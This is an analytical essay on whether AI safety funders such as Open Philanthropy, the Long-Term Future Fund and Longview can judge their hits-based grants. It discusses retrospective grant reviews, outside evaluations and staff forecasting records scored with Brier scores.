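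Counting papers, or citations by other safety researchers, provides even weaker evidence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field. Publishing this way is fast, which matters because the field changes with each new model. But approval from colleagues who share a researcher's assumptions, and often the same funder, does little to test those assumptions.

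Rules are easier to observe, but credit for them is hard to assign. Most laws have many supporters, and each can plausibly claim that its own work was decisive. The funder would have to estimate what legislators would have done without its grantee. It would also have to check whether anyone enforces the rule and whether a weak rule has taken the place of a stronger one.

Training programmes produce the most convenient numbers, such as how many people finished and how many found jobs. But some of those people would have entered the field anyway, perhaps a little later, and some take jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. If one foundation pays for both a training programme and the organisations that hire its graduates, a high placement rate also partly measures the foundation's own spending.

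False signs of success weaken the evidence even when real hits always produce a sign. In the earlier example, the good funder has a hit rate of 10% and the poor one has a hit rate of 2%. If 20% of each funder's failed grants also look like hits, the good funder will have apparent successes with 28% of its grants and the poor one with about 22%. One apparent success then shifts the odds towards "good" by only 1.3 to 1, while a genuine hit would have shifted them by 5 to 1.

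Some early signs may even be misleading. Graham wrote that Y Combinator could not recognise a big winner for about two years, and that in the meantime it could precisely measure only how many of its companies raised money after presenting to investors. He considered this number "positively misleading" because the best ideas tend to look bad at first. If every company raised money easily, Y Combinator was probably choosing ideas that were too safe. Graham gave no data for this, and he avoided calculating the current fundraising rate for fear that he would start trying to raise it. The worry is still reasonable for foundations. If a foundation judged its grants by whether other funders soon joined in, it would come to favour projects that other funders already liked.

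### The argument over feedback loops

Milan Griffes, who had been involved with both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, made a broader accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum. He claimed that the movement's funders, including Open Philanthropy and SFF, had jointly concluded that they could do without "tight feedback loops with reality". People in such a loop try something, soon find out how it went, and adjust.

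A commenter called jimrandomh pointed out that Griffes's criticism could mean several things. He agreed that the organisations could do better at getting feedback, but denied that they were worse at it than comparable organisations. He was also confident that some of them had never explicitly decided that feedback was unimportant. He was most interested in the possibility that they avoided feedback without admitting it, by forgetting discouraging information and rewarding cheerful stories, and he saw some truth in this. Griffes replied that he meant both that the organisations could do better and that they were quietly avoiding bad news.

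jimrandomh thought people avoid feedback because they expect others to shame them for bad results. He considered this fear mostly mistaken, since organisations that change course after poor results usually get a good reception. If he is right about why people avoid feedback, hits-based giving should help, because a foundation that has told everyone to expect failures has less reason to be embarrassed by one. But the policy also removes some of the pressure to review past grants, as critics predict.

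In a second post, *Feedback from where?*, Griffes gave examples of organisations that, in his view, focused on convenient numbers. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours tracked advising calls and changes of career plan instead of what its clients went on to achieve. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, focused on the number of pledges. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had passed funds to community members because of their reputations, even though they had no record of spending money well and no specific plans for it.

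Several people answered that the critic had confused the numbers an organisation publishes with the ones it uses to make decisions. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours described a fairly elaborate evaluation. He expected a few career changes to account for most of the impact, so staff looked for the most valuable ones and wrote case studies, interviewing the people involved and others who could assess their work. The previous year, an outside party had done the interviews to make flattering answers less likely. Staff also estimated the value of a random sample of less prominent cases. This took perhaps 5–10% of the team's time.

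Todd's method suits a hits-based organisation. The case studies cover the outcomes that matter most, and the random sample keeps staff from judging everything by the successes. But 80,000 Hours published only the headline results, because the case studies contained sensitive personal information. The public therefore could not check the details, although the organisation could learn from the case studies and its donors could see the evaluation.

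Supporters of Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to commit money to charity, said that it multiplied the money it had moved by its estimate of how effective each charity was, and that the estimates took past performance into account. Griffes answered that estimating what a charity will do with a donation is different from checking what it did, an objection that the other replies did not resolve. He wanted the organisation to ask a charity how it had spent, say, $5 million, form an opinion of the results, and publish it. AI safety funders could do this too. A funder that can never know whether it prevented a catastrophe can still find out whether its grantee did the research, whether the research was any good, and who used it. Another commenter similarly argued that organisations concerned with the far future should create what feedback they can, even though it is much harder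 for them to get.

Karnofsky had once been closer to Griffes's position. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled having little trust in anyone's unaided reasoning when he co-founded GiveWell. He thought good ideas came mainly from trial and error, with small adjustments each time, or from competition that rewarded whatever worked. Charities lacked both, and he hoped GiveWell's openness and measurement would help supply them. He had doubted the early AI safety researchers partly because they seemed to rely on argument alone.

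Karnofsky changed his mind after looking at history, concluding that feedback was very helpful but not always necessary. When his team looked through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, he was surprised by how many had happened roughly as their backers planned, with little of the feedback he had expected. He was also impressed by research institutions such as Bell Labs and DARPA, an American military research agency, which he thought had produced great value with little competition or accountability. Thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple reasoning to reach conclusions that looked right centuries later.

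He kept important parts of his old view. He still thought funders should be more careful with projects that lacked feedback, and that much of the effective altruism community gave this concern too little weight. He would not back an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He also admitted that his new views might be at least as wrong as the old ones.

His examples support the claim that people can produce hits without much feedback along the way. They are less useful for judging whether a funder can tell that it has produced one. Historians can identify the successes of Bell Labs because engineers built things that worked, and much the same is true of the contraceptive pill and the crops of the Green Revolution. In terms of the earlier calculation, these hits were rare but visible. An AI safety funder's hits may be both rare and hidden, and no list of famous successes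 can show how well funders do under those conditions.

Karnofsky's change of mind about AI is a more useful precedent. In 2012 he suspected that computer scientists ignored the risk because they had strong arguments against it. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Instead it attracted a good deal of favourable attention, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed with one of its main concerns, and critics did not produce the arguments Karnofsky had expected. He decided that he had been wrong, long before anyone could know whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Funders can test other premises behind their grants in the same way. But Karnofsky judged the critics' arguments himself, and outsiders would have more reason to trust such a test if the funder wrote down its prediction first and let someone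 else decide the result.

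## What have people found when they went back and checked the grants?

Outsiders have seldom checked what became of AI safety grants, and the fullest attempt covered less than $1 million. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed two rounds of LTFF grants, from November 2018 and April 2019. By then the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done such a review.

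### The fate of 23 small grants

Sempere searched for each recipient on Google and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He consulted few other people and had no access to the applications, so he relied mainly on public information and the fund's published reasons for the grants. He judged each grant by whether the recipient had achieved what the fund paid for or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable. Not all of the grants concerned AI.

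The published reasons for a grant sometimes gave reviewers little to measure its results against. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) granted $50,000 to support Lucius Caviola's two-year postdoc at Harvard. Its managers wrote that he would study the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority), and that an academic they trusted had a good impression of him. A reviewer could easily check whether he did the research, but would need another standard to judge whether it was worth the money.

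Sempere's results were as follows. The last column divides the money by the number of grants.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
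| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

In this table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. But Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" in his text and did not explain the difference. He may have been measuring success by share of money, since the 11 grants received about 41% of the total.

The success rate is uncertain because Sempere could not judge six of the grants. It is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six met expectations. Those six were also larger on average than the others and accounted for 36% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of visible results as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A critic who counts every project without a web page as a failure will therefore overstate the number of failures.

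He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He also declined to judge grants if people had told him about them without expecting an evaluation. These precautions were sensible, but they show how hard it is to find a reviewer in a small field who knows enough to judge the work and has no ties to the people doing it.

Sempere shared his individual verdicts with some of the fund's members, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful, but he published only two, as examples. He thought that most recipients had taken risky bets in good faith, that a bad public review could hurt them, and that some of his verdicts might be wrong. Readers therefore have the totals but cannot check most of the verdicts behind them.

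One of the grants Sempere reviewed was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant "more successful than expected". But he noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he could not measure.

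The other was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin told Sempere that the money had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere could not read the centre's Russian website and relied largely on Matyuhin's account when he rated the grant "as successful as expected".

The five categories also leave out the size of each success, which matters most to a hits-based funder. A reader of the review pointed out that one grant could have produced 99% of the total impact without changing anything in the table. Sempere agreed that the lack of an estimate of total value was one of the weaker parts of his work. He found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that so many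 successes meant the fund was taking too little risk.

The review was more useful as a guide to which kinds of grant tend to succeed. Recipients who had already done similar work did noticeably better, and people funded to organise conferences or workshops generally held them. Most individual researchers also produced something. Those who did not seemed to have had vaguer plans, though Sempere warned that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. A funder could use these patterns to choose better, but if it supports only people with a track record, newcomers have to work unpaid until they have one.

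The head of EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, whatever its conclusions. Other readers cautioned that the fund had changed a lot since 2018, so the results might be of little use in judging its later grants.

### Judging the funder instead of the grants

Two years later the pledge organisation Giving What We Can began to evaluate the funds it recommended to donors. Its researchers said that there had previously been no independent evaluations of evaluators' work, although Sempere's review was at least a partial exception. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers the LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, among others. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

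They recommended the LTFF because it had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use more money, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. They also thought the fund should respond to applicants faster and improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded for its grants. They attributed both problems mainly to a surge in applications that the fund had struggled to handle.

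The recommendation was advice about where to donate next. Two of the reasons for it, the fund's need for money and the lack of a better alternative, would hold even if the fund's past grants had gone badly. The criticism of the fund's records matters more for accountability, because nobody can compare a result with an expectation that the staff never wrote down.

More detail is available about Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, called the Longtermism Fund until 2023. Longview names hits-based giving among its principles. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) begins by disclosing a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose its grants, and written its public reports. It stopped writing the reports partway through the evaluation.

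Longview gave the researchers partial or full access to its reasoning on six past grants or investigations. It also gave them partial access to information on all of the fund's grants, but concealed some key considerations because they were sensitive. The researchers saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded, so they knew little about how it turned projects down. They examined one of the fund's technical grants closely and found no serious gap in the case for it, but they lacked expertise in the subject and had to take most of the key premises on trust.

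The researchers could check results for an older Longview grant, made outside the fund several years earlier. Longview had recorded forecasts of how the recipient would do on several measures and described what a bad outcome might look like. Longview did not fully assess in its follow-up documents whether the forecasts had come true, so the researchers compared the forecasts with public information. The recipient had performed at or above the level Longview expected.

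This kind of check would count against the critics' prediction that funders define success afterwards, because Longview had made its forecasts before the results came in. But the researchers checked only one grant, to an organisation they already knew, and did not publish its name or the forecasts. They also found that forecasts were optional at Longview, and that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant. If recipients who disappoint are less likely to have their grants renewed, checking only at renewal leaves out many of the worst forecasts and makes Longview's record look better than it is.

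Townsend also acknowledged that Longview's internal papers almost always considered the case against a grant, but the public reports for donors, which Giving What We Can had written, left it out. He judged the LTFF's public explanations more even-handed, though shorter. He thought Longview had the better process overall, but could not say which fund would do more good with an extra dollar. Giving What We Can therefore decided to divide its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them.

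The Transformative AI Fund replaced the LTFF in August 2026. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the earlier verdict on the LTFF does not carry over, because the new fund has a different team and remit. The fund has new full-time managers, covers only the transition to very powerful AI, and mostly makes early-stage grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Donors can still give to it through Giving What We Can's website, but the organisation does not currently recommend it and will probably evaluate it in early 2027, once the fund has a record to review.

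The LTFF's managers chose to pass roughly $1 million to the new fund rather than grant it themselves, which Giving What We Can counts as evidence in the new fund's favour. The decision shows confidence in their successors, but it is not evidence about what either team's grants have achieved.

It was right not to carry the verdict over, because a judgment of how a team chooses grants should apply only to that team. A review of results would have remained more useful, because the new managers and their donors could use findings about which kinds of LTFF grant worked, regardless of who made them.

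### The game that nobody could find

In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is the difficulty of designing an AI system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to make people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no mention of the game outside the fund's public database. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator, in 2020, and had since stopped developing it.

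The LTFF manager who led the assessment of the grant accepted that it looked bad in retrospect, though the developer might still publish something. He said he probably would not make the grant again. The grant dated from a time when donors connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made money abundant and good projects hard to find. He also argued that most early-stage ventures end this way, and that $100,000 buys only a few months of a competent software engineer's time.

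Even a finished game might have been hard to evaluate. Another LTFF manager cited an existing game in which an AI devotes itself to making paperclips. It attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and explained the ideas well, but this manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The first manager replied that several people had told him they discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. He suggested that a question in one of Open Philanthropy's surveys of the field might settle this. Such a survey could identify people who remember the game as an influence, but could not easily show whether they would have entered the field without it.

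The critic claimed to have found many worse cases, including creators who had produced hardly any content and independent researchers who had published nothing. He did not list them, so readers could not tell whether they were typical of the fund's grants or the worst of them. Several commenters asked for a fair sample instead. An LTFF manager offered to compare his list with the progress reports that recipients submit every six months.

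Commenters also complained that there were hardly any public checks of this kind. One found in 2022 that EA Funds, which also supports global health and animal welfare, had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of the results. When someone pointed him to Sempere's review, he said he had not known about it, but that a review of two dozen grants from one fund did not change his overall conclusion.

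The LTFF's managers largely agreed. One said that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time. Another said the fund had commissioned some retrospective work, been unhappy with the result, and was looking for a better approach. This is evidence that the managers had some interest in reviewing past grants, but donors got little from the effort.

### What the main funder reports about itself

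Open Philanthropy's annual reviews contain some evidence about its AI grants, mostly highlights. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes about $25 million in spending on better benchmarks (standard tests) for AI agents. According to the review, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to help measure whether AI systems could assist with cyberattacks or creating pandemics.

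This is a fairly strong claim of success because the named users could confirm or deny it, although one of them, OpenAI, had received a grant from Open Philanthropy. It omits how many benchmarks nobody used, what staff expected when they made the grants, and whether the tests changed what any government or company did. The other highlights are weaker evidence. A graduate of the MATS training programme won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference. The New York Times praised Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, was shortlisted for two awards.

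Staff chose these examples after seeing how the projects turned out, so the examples cannot show how the average grant did. Berger also reported setbacks for AI policy in 2024, such as the California governor's veto of a safety bill, and thought it hard to say how much of the opposition had been inevitable.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger publicly regretted not objecting to a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, a large old house near Oxford intended as a conference venue. He had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy and missed the damage to other people's reputations when the house became known as an "effective altruist castle". He was specific about his error of judgment, but it concerned public perception, which is much easier to observe than the effect of a research grant.

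Open Philanthropy's staff also predicted the main outcomes of the grants they approved and tracked those predictions. GiveWell, its former partner, has used similar records to review its own grants. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses a review of its 2020 funding for New Incentives, a charity that pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children for routine vaccinations. Staff compared the results with their original estimate and concluded that the grants had been about twice as cost-effective as predicted.

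GiveWell could do this because researchers can measure vaccination rates. An AI safety funder has no such measure of its final goal, but it could compare each prediction about papers, staff or users with what happened. Publishing the comparison for each grant would show the public the disappointments along with the highlights.

An outsider repeating Sempere's exercise for the largest funder would first need a complete list of its grants. Berger warned in the review of 2024 that the organisation's public database was becoming a less accurate picture of its work because it generally omitted grants funded by donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed that year. Berger was considering whether to retire the database.

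### How much of the money anyone has checked

The share of AI safety money that has had a public look-back depends on what counts as a look-back. The table applies three standards, from strictest to loosest, and compares the money that meets each one with the $519 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and 2025 combined.

| Standard | Grants that meet it | Money | Compared with $519 million |
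|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the funder published a finding about the individual grant | Miles's videos, the Moscow centre and the video game | $189,000 | 0.04% |
| Someone outside the funder published at least the combined results | Sempere's 23 grants and the video game | $903,650 | 0.17% |
| As above, or the funder reported that others were using some of the work | The same grants and Open Philanthropy's benchmark projects | about $25.9 million | 5% |

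These percentages are too high, because the comparison ignores every other funder and all of Open Philanthropy's spending before 2024, and some of Sempere's grants had little to do with AI. The older Longview grant is missing because its size is not public. The $30 million grant to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy promised to review, is also missing.

Much of the money is also too recent to judge. Coefficient Giving reports that its total giving grew by more than half in 2025, and a researcher who received a grant that year may have barely started. If reviewers wait two years, as Sempere did, they could fairly examine grants made up to about the end of 2024 by late 2026. But the grants in the second row come to only about 0.5% of the $168 million for 2024 alone.

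The number of grants gives a similar impression. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, saved a copy of Coefficient Giving's AI page, which put the total at more than 480 grants. None of the three grants in the first row came from Coefficient Giving's AI programme.

The critics predicted that a hits-based funder would seldom look back at its grants. As far as the public can see, they are right about AI safety. The evidence about private checks is more mixed, because the LTFF collected progress reports, Longview sometimes recorded forecasts, and Open Philanthropy tracked its staff's predictions. The record also doesn't show that hits-based giving caused the lack of public reviews. Sempere withheld his verdicts to protect the recipients, and the LTFF's managers said they lacked time.

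Cost is a weaker excuse for large funders than for small ones. In the discussion of the video game, one commenter thought a fund might reasonably spend 2–8% of its budget on evaluation, though he doubted donors would like it. Another calculated that if a fund giving $1 million a year set aside 2%, it would have $60,000 after three years, enough to pay a competent outsider for four to six months. At the same rate, Coefficient Giving would have about $20 million to check the $1 billion or more it expects to spend on AI in 2026.

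## Could any result show that a hits-based funder chose badly?

More reviews of past grants would do little good if a hits-based funder could explain away whatever the reviewers found. The objection that it can do so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The funder predicts that most of its grants will fail, so a failure is no evidence that it chose badly.
2. Successes are rare, and the funder decides afterwards which of its grants to call successes.
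3. Therefore no outcome can count against the funder.

If the argument is sound, the claim that the funder chooses well is unfalsifiable, because no possible observation would count against it.

### One failure and many

The first premise is true of a single grant, but the earlier calculation showed that it is false of a long run of grants without a recognisable hit. At a research event in June 2017, Karnofsky said that a hits-based funder might make ten bets and be fine with nine having no impact (transcribed in Open Philanthropy 2017). Taken literally, this is a claim about how often hits occur, and fifty bets without one would be strong evidence against it.

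But a funder could explain away a run of failures. Open Philanthropy's 2016 phrase, "more than 90% likely to fail", sets no minimum rate of success. After fifty misses, a funder could decide that its hit rate was 1% instead of 10% and that its hits would be ten times as large. The expected value would stay the same, while the chance of fifty misses in a row would rise from 0.5% to 61%. The funder could revise its estimates again after the next few hundred misses. A run of failures is therefore strong evidence only against a funder that has said roughly how often it expects to succeed and how large a success would be. Without such a target, even a measured success rate is hard to interpret, as the differing reactions to Sempere's figures for the LTFF showed.

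### Who names the hits

The second premise is partly true. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, its current explainer of the policy, describes three successes:

- Its grants to David Baker's laboratory, which began in 2017, helped pay for AI tools for designing proteins. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- It was the first major funder of the movement to allow more housing, which has since won reforms in California and New York.
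- Its animal welfare grantees won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens.

Coefficient Giving chose these examples, but outsiders can check them against decisions that the Nobel committee, legislators and companies had already made. The funder also names disappointments. Its grants for gene-drive technology against malaria have not yet saved lives, and governments never authorised most of the pandemic preparedness spending that its grantees sought after COVID-19. So it sometimes counts a result against a grant. But none of the successes or disappointments it describes came from an AI safety grant.

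In Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, Berger admitted that he had struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record crisply. Staff drew up a list of its biggest wins for the change of name. The entries on global health and farm animals give numbers of lives saved and animals helped. For AI, staff wrote that the organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". That may well be true, but it concerns the size and quality of a field, and it could be true even if the field had done nothing to make AI less dangerous.

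A success that a funder did not foresee is weak evidence of skill, though its good effects are just as real and the funder does nothing wrong by recognising it. Suppose that each AI grant had a 1% chance of leading to something impressive, whoever chose it. A funder that picked 480 grantees at random, roughly the number of grants Coefficient Giving had made by early 2026, would still have about five impressive results to list among its biggest wins.

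Coefficient Giving's policy is not to fund a project if staff are unsure what success would look like. If staff follow this policy, they have some idea of success before making each AI grant, and a reviewer could compare that idea with the result. Results can therefore count against a hits-based funder if it commits beforehand to a description of success and lets someone else see it.

### Hoffman's essay

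Benjamin Hoffman's 2017 essay *Effective altruism is self-recommending* made the broader charge that confidence in GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had grown as their work became harder to check. GiveWell began by estimating how much good existing charities did per dollar. Hoffman admired the method, but as far as he could tell, nobody had tested the estimates against later results. GiveWell tracked its own impact by counting website visits and the money donors gave on its advice, which are measures of how much people trusted it.

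GiveWell Labs then drew on this reputation to move into areas with less evidence. Later, Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Hoffman took this as a claim to know better than the people running OpenAI. He thought that at each step the funder treated the trust it had already received as a reason to be given more. He compared it to a borrower who keeps rolling over a loan, and to a child who puts the stickers on his own behaviour chart. He wanted people to wait for audited results before giving the funder more responsibility, and accepted that this would slow down good programmes too.

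One commenter replied that a funder moves to a speculative project because it expects the project to do more good, and that it can therefore rationally think it has become more effective. Hoffman agreed that the funder should raise its estimate of its own effectiveness somewhat. But he warned that it might just be getting more credulous, and said it should not treat its own claims as evidence that they are true.

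These positions are compatible. Suppose a funder has a proven programme that does 1 unit of good per dollar and finds a speculative project that it estimates would do 10. It thinks the estimate has a 10% chance of being right, and that otherwise the project would do 0.2. The project's expected value is 1.18 units per dollar (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.2), so the funder should switch, and it can reasonably expect to do 18% more good. But it has learned nothing about whether its estimates are reliable. If it cites the switch as proof of good judgment when it asks donors to trust its next estimate, it makes Hoffman's mistake.

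Coefficient Giving now concedes part of this. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants when a risky grant's value is very uncertain.

Other commenters corrected or qualified the essay:

- Hoffman had suggested that readers could not easily tell that GiveWell had come to doubt its recommendation of VillageReach. A commenter found a GiveWell post from March 2012 reporting that a fresh look at the evidence had raised significant questions. Hoffman accepted that this was straightforward.
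- Another thought that Hoffman made Good Ventures sound like a distant donor trusting strangers, when it shared an office with Open Philanthropy. Hoffman answered that when he last checked, Tuna was the foundation's only dedicated employee, so it had to rely heavily on the staff whose work it was paying for.
- Someone else argued that wanting a board seat requires only having something useful to add, which even a person who knows less than the managers might have. Hoffman called this a decent alternative explanation.

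Hoffman criticised EA Funds, whose first managers all came from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. A defender of the funds predicted that the managers would report how their grants had turned out, because donations would fall if the funds did badly. A year later, a commenter looked for a track record and found only lists of grants and dollar amounts. Another pointed out that a year was too short to judge many of the results, but thought the managers should at least report on shorter-term goals. The failed prediction modestly supports Hoffman's view that donors were trusting the funds without seeing results.

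### An attempt to count the hits

A few months before Hoffman's essay, Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) proposed testing the strategy on older foundations. Wildeford found the strategy plausible, but worried that a funder without skill at choosing would in effect be giving at random. Its results would then only be average for its field, which might be worse than those of the best proven charities. He offered $1,500 to the first person who could answer the question to his satisfaction.

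In one version of the study, a researcher would take the ten largest foundations of 1975–2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by everything the foundations had spent. Wildeford said he would be "pretty convinced" if the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. This would have counted the cost of the failures, which Karnofsky's historical examples left out. Wildeford also said what result would persuade him before anyone had collected the data, as critics would like funders to do.

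By March 2017 a volunteer had taken on the project, and Wildeford and a colleague had raised the payment to $2,000. Their revised plan was to compare five large aid funders that took a hits-based approach with five that relied on evidence. The researcher would pick four grants from each, two that looked especially promising and two that looked average. Wildeford and his colleague would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them.

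The project failed for lack of data. In an August 2017 update to *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford reported that most big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that existing records usually started after 2000. He has not added any results since.

The revised plan had weaknesses too. The researcher would have chosen only from each funder's ten largest grants, missing hits that started small, such as MATS. The study also could not have settled much about AI safety. Wildeford acknowledged that nobody may ever know the value of work to prevent human extinction.

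### Predictions on the record

A funder can partly answer the unfalsifiability objection by writing down what it expects before it makes a grant. Staff name an event, a probability and a date, and later check whether the event happened. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the organisation's first experiments with this to early 2016, so staff were already doing it when Hoffman complained about unchecked forecasts. The results became public only when Prieto (2022) reported them in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

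Staff could include predictions in the internal paper recommending a grant. They logged these in a database after approval, and the grant investigator usually scored them as true or false when the grant came up for renewal or the deadline passed. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million granted. Of these, 1,345 had come due and staff had scored 743 as true or false. The table groups Prieto's figures into five bands.

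| Probability that staff gave | Predictions scored | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 39 | 80% |

The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted. The main exception was events they gave more than a 90% chance, of which only five out of eight happened.

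Accuracy was less impressive. Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on a very different set of questions.

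The score breaks down as 0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250. The 0.004 is a tiny penalty for poor calibration, and the 0.250 is the uncertainty in the events themselves, about half of which happened. The 0.037 is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not. The maximum resolution here is 0.25, so staff achieved about 15% of it. Prieto passed on a colleague's explanation that good resolution takes research, while investigators made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

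Resolution matters more than calibration in judging whether a hits-based funder chooses well. If a funder estimated that every grant had a 10% chance of becoming a hit, and a tenth of them did, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated but would show no ability to tell one grant from another.

Investigators usually scored their own predictions, so they could have chosen easy questions or resolved doubtful cases in their own favour without meaning to. In his workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto wrote that he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Having outsiders score the predictions would help, but he worried about confidentiality, their lack of background knowledge, and the strain on relations with grantees.

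Missing scores could also bias the result. Staff had not yet scored 487 of the predictions that were due, mainly because the grants might still come up for renewal. The overall score would worsen to 0.25 only if those predictions averaged about 0.30, which is clearly worse than always answering 50%. That seems unlikely, but nobody outside the organisation can check.

Coefficient Giving now claims that tracking forecasts helps staff "steadily improve" their judgment, but in the 2022 slides Prieto found that accuracy did not seem to be improving over time. Staff may have improved since then, but Coefficient Giving has not published figures that would show it.

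### What a correct forecast leaves open

A forecast can come true even if the grant was a poor choice. The table uses four of Prieto's examples, shortened.

| Prediction | What it tests | What remains unknown if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| The grantee will hire analysts within three months. | Whether staff understood the grantee's ability to hire | Whether the analysts do anything useful |
| A trusted expert will think the work is very good after two years. | Whether the work meets that expert's standards | Whether the expert shares the funder's mistakes |
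| Staff will want to renew the grant. | Whether the grant satisfied the funder | Whether the funder should have been satisfied |
| The grantee will help to win more than 20 new cage-free commitments. | Whether the campaign produced promises | Whether companies keep them, and whether they would have made them anyway |

The Brier score weights each of these predictions equally, regardless of the stakes. As Prieto noted, the probability of an event is unrelated to its importance. A funder could score very well by predicting that its grantees would write papers, even if nobody found the papers useful.

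Near-term milestones are most informative when staff already have good reason to think that reaching them will lead to something valuable. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that some of Open Philanthropy's grants, such as those for criminal justice reform campaigns, depended on fairly tangible near-term results, while others depended on speculative forecasts. AI safety grants depend on both. Staff can predict whether a research group will finish a project, but the case for the grant also depends on how AI will develop and whether the research will matter once it has.

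Long-range forecasts are much harder to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, partly because they were often too vague to judge. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions looked ahead four years or more. Its longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its shorter-range ones, but Prieto suspected that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed especially hard.

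GiveWell has tried to forecast value as well as milestones. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a January 2022 grant for chlorine dispensers that make drinking water safer. Staff had given a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate would put the programme at six to eight times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, or better. A wrong forecast of this kind would bear directly on whether the grant was a good choice. But by April 2023 staff did not have enough new data to update the estimate, so they could not yet tell whether the forecast was right.

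GiveWell scored 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. They were reasonably well calibrated but tended to be too optimistic about how quickly work would happen. GiveWell publishes forecasts on the page for each grant, so readers can see what staff expected of a particular charity. It has posted some questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Open Philanthropy released totals and a few anonymous examples.

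Those totals include AI grants, but Prieto gave no separate score for them, and none of his examples is about AI. He reported that three-quarters of the organisation's focus areas had Brier scores better than 0.25 but did not name the remaining areas, so AI safety could be one of them.

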